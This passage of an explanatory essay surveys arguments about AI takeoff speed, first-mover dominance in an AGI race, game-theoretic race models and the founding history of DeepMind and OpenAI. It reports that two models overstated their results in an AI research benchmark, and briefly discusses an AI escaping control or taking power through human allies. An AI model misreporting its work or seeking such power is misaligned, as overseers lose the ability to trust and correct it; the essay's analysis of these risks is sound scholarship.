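He had made a similar argument about minds in a 2006 mailing-list reply with the subject line *Two draft papers*. A person shares ideas within her own head far more easily than with anyone else, yet most innovation comes from ideas that many people share. A lone AI would therefore need an enormous advantage in sharing ideas internally to outpace everyone else.

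Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had left his team's brains unchanged. Writing and science had also changed what people knew but not the brains they thought with, so he argued that the history of such inventions could not show what would happen when brains changed too. Hanson replied that history was still relevant evidence. He estimated that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had each sped up growth by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to predict that the arrival of humans would have by far the largest effect. Hanson also noted that an AI might have the power to change its own design without the wisdom to improve it.

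Hanson's position allows for rapid growth. He objected to what he called a "local" explosion, in which a small team starts with "resources that are tiny on a global scale" and finds one big innovation in software design (quoted in Muehlhauser, *Hanson on intelligence explosion*, 2016). Hanson has so far been closer to the truth on that question, since the language models of the 2020s came from large companies that spent enormous sums and often built on one another's published ideas. But the argument that AI could improve AI still applies to large companies, and one of them could still pull ahead.

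Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought the change would be gradual but still extremely fast. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained. He expected the change to be gradual mainly because somebody would probably build an AI that is good at research before anyone built one that is superb at it, and the earlier AI would already have sped up progress.

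Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, which share most of our DNA but have no technology, as a hint that a few final changes can make an enormous difference. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected for the ability to build technology, so an easy improvement to that ability could take a long time to appear. AI companies, he argued, deliberately look for useful abilities, so they would find most of them sooner. His argument is weaker for abilities that companies are not looking for, or that have no value until they are nearly complete.

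### What could slow it down

Rendall and colleagues say that *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, may be one of the strongest cases for doubting that human-level AI would set off rapid further progress. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, that one slow stage can hold up a process however fast the others become, and that chips and electricity are limited. He draws on research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

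That figure also supports the opposing argument. Chip density doubled about twenty times in those decades, while research effort doubled only about four times. In the growth model, those rates imply that λ was about five times as large as β, well above the level needed for growth to accelerate if research effort rose in step with the chips. So the growing difficulty of finding ideas does not by itself rule out an explosion. Thorstad's points about slow stages and physical limits are harder to answer this way, because the model leaves out both.

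Another objection comes from chess. According to a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, even though computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Self-improving AI might likewise make only steady gains. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and every extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. As Ord points out, a straight line in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Whether a growth curve bends upward or downward can depend on the choice of units, which nobody has settled. For example, Legg and Hutter's scale stops at 1, so an intelligence explosion could never appear on it as runaway growth.

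In *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, describe three feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software; in the second, it designs better chips; and in the third, it builds more chips with the help of robots. Software is the quickest to change because it needs no new factories. If progress in software alone ran out, better chips could restart it, and more chip factories could do so after that, although each takes longer. The type of explosion also matters for the idea of a race, because one company could go through a software explosion inside its own data centres, while an explosion that needed factories and machine tools would involve suppliers in many countries.

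The growth equation treats improvement as continuous. Ord's own contribution is to account for the delay between improvements, since in practice an AI company trains a model, uses it in research and then trains the next one. He calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. With an exponent of 1.2, continuous improvement made capability grow without limit by time 5. If improvements arrive only once per unit of time, capability instead goes from 1 to 2, 4.3, 10, 26 and then 76 at time 5. Growth still accelerates, but capability remains finite.

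Ord proves that in a model of this kind, capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the gains from successive generations add up without limit and the generations get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Solomonoff's generations do get shorter quickly enough, since two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. But if every generation takes at least a day, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much progress each generation makes. Ord thinks some minimum of this kind is very likely, because training runs and chip factories take time.

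He therefore expects growth to speed up while AI is replacing people in research, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop cannot get any shorter, and eventually level off. Even this could be dangerous, because if AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress. A rival a few months behind would then be much further behind in capability than before. Ord's result is evidence against growth becoming infinitely fast, but a takeoff could still be fast enough to decide a race.

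### Measurements from 2026

Until recently, most of this debate relied on analogies with evolution, farming and computer chips. Researchers can now measure how much AI contributes to AI research, though the results conflict.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). It calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. One would expect such an acceleration if AI had begun to speed up AI research. But the data come from one company, and loss alone cannot be used to determine how much of the acceleration is due to AI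 systems doing research and how much to human ideas or greater spending.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested research judgement directly on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The AI or human being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding program ran the experiments for everyone so that programming skill would not affect the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If computing power is the bottleneck, choosing better experiments matters a great deal, because researchers can learn more from the same machines.

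Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It let models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could invent one themselves.

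These findings are compatible if AI has become very good at deciding which experiment to run next but is still poor at devising new methods. In the growth model, research effort would then rise with AI capability, but not yet in proportion to it, and the human share of the work could still determine the speed of progress. With a doubling every three months, the October results may soon be out of date.

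*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, applied the feedback argument month by month. In it, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. In the forecast behind the scenario, the AI programmer speeds up AI research about 5 times compared with people working alone. An AI that outdoes the best human researchers speeds it up 25 times, which would fit a year of progress into about two weeks.

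The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, brought its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. They are much less sure how soon AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, and put the chance of that happening before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. If that estimate is too high, the forecast dates will move later again.

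## Why was the first to reach AGI expected to dominate?

An intelligence explosion would give one developer an extremely capable AI very quickly, but a rival might have its own explosion a few weeks later. To expect a single winner, one must also expect the rival to be too late. Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that it would be in *Superintelligence* (2014). He had been writing since 2002 about the world that could result, in which one power is in charge.

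### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one. A group with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology might create a singleton by using that lead to stop everybody else from catching up.

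Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent arms races, and he cited Mark Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and war on the danger of such races. But he also saw a risk that if a singleton went bad, there would be no healthier neighbour to overtake it, take in its emigrants or set an example. His list of outcomes to avoid included a single state gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm the rest of humanity.

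### How big a lead is big enough?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether any project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world, depends largely on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading projects. To estimate the gap, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The loser was about one month behind in putting a person into space, 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, and five years behind with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads.

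If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it side by side, and none is likely to get overwhelmingly far ahead. If it lasts months, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

A simple formula relates the two. If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path, then:

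$$\frac{\text{leader's capability}}{\text{follower's capability}} = 2^{L/d}$$

For a six-month lead, this gives the ratios mentioned earlier, 1.4 with yearly doubling and 64 with monthly doubling. A one-month lead would give only 1.06 and 2. Doubling the speed of progress has the same effect on the ratio as doubling the lead. But nobody knows how capability on such a scale would convert into military or economic power, so we can't use the formula to determine whether a ratio of 64 is enough to dominate.

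A project can also win without finishing takeoff before its rival begins, as long as progress speeds up along the way. Bostrom imagined two projects, six months apart, that each need a year to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Each AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, then three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the point of rapid self-improvement until month 15. Bostrom compared the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first one gets over the top.

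Followers can usually copy the leader, spy on it, or at least learn from it that something is possible. Bostrom accepted this, but suggested that a follower who fell too far behind might be unable to use the leader's discoveries. He also pointed out that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach, though this does not yet help AI companies, which still have large human staffs. Secrecy also has limits. In one of Bostrom's own examples, British government cryptographers had worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

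A project's size matters as well as its speed. Paul Christiano raised this in a comment on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. The group was discussing a team with a billion-dollar budget, and Christiano noted that even if it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize everybody else's. He agreed that very fast progress could give a project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need a much smaller productivity gain to reach the same scale. His point about confiscation still holds, and is one reason to expect any winner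 to be a government.

### The nuclear monopoly

The usual precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thought the country may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have obtained one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear programme, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated. In 1946 it proposed a milder option, the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have taken control of nuclear technology and the great powers would have given up their UN vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

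A four-year lead in nuclear weapons did not produce a singleton. Bostrom attributed this partly to how destructive a nuclear war would have been and partly to the caution of human organisations, which rarely risk everything. He argued that a superintelligent AI might be less cautious, and that a country with a large enough lead might be able to disarm its rivals without killing anyone, which would be much more tempting. These reasons why AI might turn out differently do not come from the nuclear case itself.

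The US nuclear monopoly may also have been weaker than it looks. One member of the reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The few bombs that existed in 1945 would probably not have crippled it, and might have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe.

Nuclear weapons are also a poor analogy for the central part of Bostrom's argument. A bomb cannot help design a better bomb, so the American lead did not grow by itself. In a document on international security, OpenAI likewise treats the early Cold War as the closest historical parallel, but it is referring to a range of new technologies that together changed security. OpenAI adds that both AI's progress and its geopolitical effects are substantially uncertain.

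### A model of the race

A year before *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom helped to write a warning about what happens when several teams all believe that the first to finish will win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assumed that the first AI would be extremely powerful and asked how many precautions the teams would take. The rules of their model are as follows:

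- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and μ (mu).
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everybody.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

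Suppose that nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves, and that all the teams choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely, by ε, in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

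$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the answer is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Suppose μ is 1, meaning that the most capable team possible gains as much from its skill as a team could gain by abandoning all precautions. Two bitter enemies then choose a safety level of one half, and a disaster happens half the time. With five, the safety level falls to one fifth.

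Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or everybody's. For μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

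Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, though there are exceptions when each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. The risk also falls if skill matters more. With μ at 2, for instance, two bitterly opposed teams take full precautions if neither knows anything about either team's capability.

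The percentages depend on made-up inputs, so they are not forecasts. But Armstrong and colleagues used the pattern to recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects, and favouring kinds of research in which recklessness gains little. In their model, people who believe that a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction have the maximum enmity of 1, so the belief that coming second would be ruinous helps to cause the disaster.

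Armstrong and his colleagues' finding about knowledge is open to challenge. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is a long, uncertain one before AGI, when states can misjudge what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps is mainly worried about war, and Armstrong and his colleagues about faulty AI, so greater openness could reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of faulty AI, or the reverse.

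### When is it rational to race?

In the 2013 model, every team is already in the race and chooses only how careful to be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when a country would choose to speed up. The three work at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Any acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

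The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, if:

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter, so that the left side comes to 2. The payoffs are then:

| | Cost of catastrophe *c* = 1 | Cost of catastrophe *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
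| Neither accelerates | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for the faster, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When *c* is 1, a country whose rival holds back can raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by accelerating, so an agreement to hold back is hard to keep. When *c* is 3, accelerating would lower its payoff from 6 to 5, so both countries are content to hold back as long as each trusts the other to do so. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, since a payoff of 3 is better than 1. Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification because the countries lack a way to check on each other.

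That last result depends on the assumption, which they acknowledge, that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer doubled *c* from 3 to 6, both countries would get 0 from racing together, and each would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. The size of *A* − *B* matters just as much. If followers can copy cheaply and avoid the leader's mistakes, *B* could be larger than *A*, and neither country would have any reason to hurry. The model therefore shows how much of the case for racing depends on assuming that the first to AGI would dominate, but it does not show that the assumption is true.

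Abraham and colleagues also considered a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that breaks the agreement loses those benefits. Cooperation is harder if the countries believe AGI is close.

### Would rivals let anyone win?

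A country that expected to lose everything could, instead of racing, attack the leader's project before it succeeded. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing is extremely dangerous if the assumptions that lead a government to race are true. These are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that other states are rational and know this. One reason for the danger is that a rational rival would try to stop the leader.

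In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on this expectation. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to get superintelligence alone, and will stop it with cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They deny advocating attacks and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable.

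*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts much of what Aschenbrenner says about the power of superintelligence, but it expects rivals to try to stop any one country from acquiring it. Yet it also recommends staying competitive so that nobody else gets there first. It is hard to see how a country could reassure its rivals that it will not acquire superintelligence while also making sure that it would be the first to do so.

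Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could usefully slow both sides down but doubt that it could stop AI progress permanently. They also warn that if companies learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

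Fear of a rival's AGI could start a war even if AGI would not bring dominance. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. A little evidence for this comes from exercises in which RAND asked participants to advise the US government after an AGI had been developed. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

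Mueller and his colleague David Frelinger later proposed a strategy that would neither restrict AI progress nor try to win the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The idea comes from the nuclear forces that made the Cold War more stable, since a country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first. The strategy would be most useful if a country could survive a rival's AGI lead, and of little use if superintelligence could defeat any defence.

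### Would the advantage last?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks such a lead would be survivable for any country with well-protected nuclear weapons. In his chapter in the same collection, he responds to Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could disable an opponent's nuclear forces before they could fire. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so even an extremely capable AI could not be confident that the plan would work.

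The defender could also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or choosing launch plans by flipping coins. If the attacker's missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could hide small nuclear devices in the attacker's country. Fearon points out that smugglers already get enormous quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders.

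Fearon's most telling example is North Korea. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, yet nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the side that cares more may be willing to run the greater risk. Even if AGI made one country vastly richer than its rivals, that country could not safely conquer those with nuclear weapons.

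Fearon admits that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat his argument, though he considers such powers fanciful. His argument is also weaker if takeoff is fast, because some of his countermeasures take years to build and a fast takeoff might last weeks. He accepts that the first country to use AGI well in conventional war might be able to seize territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war to keep, and he mentions that better targeting could help China in an attack on Taiwan. His argument is strongest against the claim that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the whole world, and it allows that a lead could matter a great deal in a particular war.

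Even a brilliant weapon design has to be funded and manufactured, and troops have to be trained, before an army can use it. Mueller assumes that AGI would take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies, armed forces and governments. If he is right, a six-month lead could disappear before the leader had made much use of its AGI. People who expect AI to run the factories and write the plans will think he underestimates how fast these delays would shrink, although AI could not speed up political decisions as easily.

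CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

1. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
2. It could give a country more influence over the world's information.
3. It could provide new military capabilities.
4. It could escape human control on a large scale.
5. It could have political effects that follow from all of these.

Only the first three are straightforward advantages for whoever has AGI, and CNAS stresses that all five could work in complicated ways and have limits. The think tank also plans for the possibility that the first country to reach AGI will not keep its lead. It separately considers a period when only the United States or China has AGI and a later period when both do. It also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which assumes that a country in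 second place might be able to catch up.

Defenders of the dominance claim have two main replies. One is that even a slow takeoff could produce a winner. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used historical cases to argue this against people who thought gradual progress would leave many projects close together, trading and stealing one another's ideas. The arithmetic is similar to Aschenbrenner's. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a three-year lead would be worth thirty years of progress at today's rate, and armies that far ahead have won very one-sided wars. But this assumes the lead stays at three years. If copying also became ten times as fast, the lead would shrink to less than four months and would be worth no more than a three-year lead is today.

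Kokotajlo soon decided that one of his main arguments was "importantly flawed", and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. In the 2014 reading group's discussion, he later defended another historical example, the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Other members had objected that the Spanish owed their victories to disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war and ending up in charge when it was over.

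The other reply is that one country might outgrow the rest. If two economies start out equal and AGI lets one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early gains that fade from those that reinforce themselves, and suggests that AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that could make a lead permanent. For that to happen, the leader would have to keep the faster growth to itself for years, although its rivals would have every reason to copy, buy or steal the technology. And if Fearon is right, an economy ten times the size would give the leader enormous influence over trade and smaller countries, but no safe way to overthrow a nuclear-armed government.

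These arguments assume that the people who build AGI can control it. Bostrom thought that a project in control of the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. But he also wrote that the power would lie more immediately in the system itself, which might be able to assert itself against its makers as well as everyone else. In that case, a country would gain nothing by being first, and a longer lead would help only if the country used the extra time to make the system safe.

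## How did AGI become the stated goal of AI companies?

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for Ben Goertzel's book, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI. Legg had met Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, at a lecture on AI safety, according to the biographer Sebastian Mallaby in an interview that TBPN Digest (2026) summarised.

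They went to the United States to look for money. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Mallaby's book about Hassabis, Yudkowsky then introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history for The New York Times, describes a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco townhouse where Hassabis, then 34, approached him after a year of preparation. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though they have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million, Business Insider reported.

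DeepMind thus found its first big investor through people who already expected an intelligence explosion, though Thiel may not have expected one himself. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book, suggests that he liked DeepMind partly because so few others would have backed it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing in the company because it had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream.

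People often name Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype and a major funder of work on AI risk, as DeepMind's other original backer. Tallinn corrected this in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He had missed the first round, but his fund invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Hassabis disliked raising money, and in 2014 he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google for more than $500 million. Mallaby says the founders set two safety conditions for the deal: Google would not use the technology for weapons, and an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI. The founders were treating AGI as an event that would need its own rules at a time when their best-known program played old video games. Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has since compromised on military work. Hassabis told Mallaby that he saw himself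 as succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as a steward of it, because nobody in a race can easily slow down alone.

### A "Manhattan Project for AI"

The sale alarmed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had tried to talk Hassabis out of it, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, praised it on his blog in February 2015. Both men therefore knew the argument that the first superintelligence might decide everything. It is harder to tell how much the book changed their plans. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' messages from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's website, and none of them mentions Bostrom. According to a reader's comment beneath the collection, Musk and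 Altman each met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

The collection begins with an email that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get start-up-like rewards if it worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

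A better-known story about OpenAI's origins involves a quarrel between Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Page called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life, and Musk later described the insult as the last straw. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, but Isaacson dates it to 2013. If it happened at the party, it came too late to explain Altman's email.

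Altman and Musk wanted to keep any one company from controlling AGI. In June, Altman proposed a mission to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as a basic requirement. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, all of them rich. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

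The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit made more of these messages public, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists them. In October 2015, Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. In November, Musk proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind", to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He added that if he really believed AI was the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he ought to act on it.

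OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in commitments because a smaller figure would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. The founders publicly described their goal as advancing "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, a vaguer phrase than Altman's "first general AI".

Three weeks later, Hassabis wrote to Musk to object that publishing the code of advanced AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher whom OpenAI had just hired from Google, thought this argument depended on a "hard takeoff", an older term for a fast takeoff. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he reasoned, open publication could help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to set off a hard takeoff. He concluded, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should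 become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment.

In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He guessed that its chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever was more cautious, telling Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that powerful computers mattered less than people who might have those ideas.

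### Who would control the first AGI?

By July 2017, Sutskever had changed his mind about how much computers mattered. In a memo called "The business of building AGI", he argued that AGI required fast enough hardware, and that someone could probably build it with less than $10 billion worth. He wanted OpenAI to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage", which would give it a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Donations were unlikely to pay for that, so the founders began to discuss a for-profit company.

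They could not agree on who would run it. Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, would hold three seats between them. That would have given Musk a majority at first, but he expected the board to grow to about sixteen, which would cut his share of votes to a quarter.

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman, who had nearly accepted Musk's terms, wrote to him and Altman to say they had made a mistake. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis would create one, so they thought it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, and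 quitting would no longer be much of a threat.

Sutskever and Brockman applied the threshold view to the question of who should control OpenAI. They thought that Musk's temporary control of the company could become permanent control of the world if AGI arrived while he held a majority. In an ordinary business, by contrast, a founder with too much control can do only so much damage, and investors or staff can usually go elsewhere. The two also asked Altman why he cared so much about becoming chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

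Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with a plan for a major expansion, including a huge data centre. He also wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Musk left the board in February.

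### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018, OpenAI published its charter, which made it the company's official mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". A week earlier, Altman had sent Musk a draft that defined AGI in terms of "creative work" only. The final version dropped the word "creative", so the definition covered routine work too.

OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's stated reason was that a race in the last stages of development might leave no time for safety precautions.

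The promise directly addresses the enmity between teams that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled five years earlier, because it commits OpenAI to being content with a rival's success, at least if OpenAI approves of the rival.

But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals were value-aligned and who would estimate the odds of success. In early 2018 its only serious rival was DeepMind. Musk had called DeepMind's outlook a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and Sutskever and Brockman had written that they too feared a dictatorship under Hassabis. The founders had started OpenAI because they did not trust DeepMind, the leading project, so it is hard to see when they would have agreed to join it.

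The promise survived OpenAI's first big restructuring. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, Altman repeated in a draft announcement that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. In April 2026 OpenAI issued a new statement of principles. Euronews (2026) compared it with the earlier one and found no mention of stepping aside. OpenAI now describes itself as "a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago" and promises to be open about any changes to its principles.

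### A contract that depended on AGI

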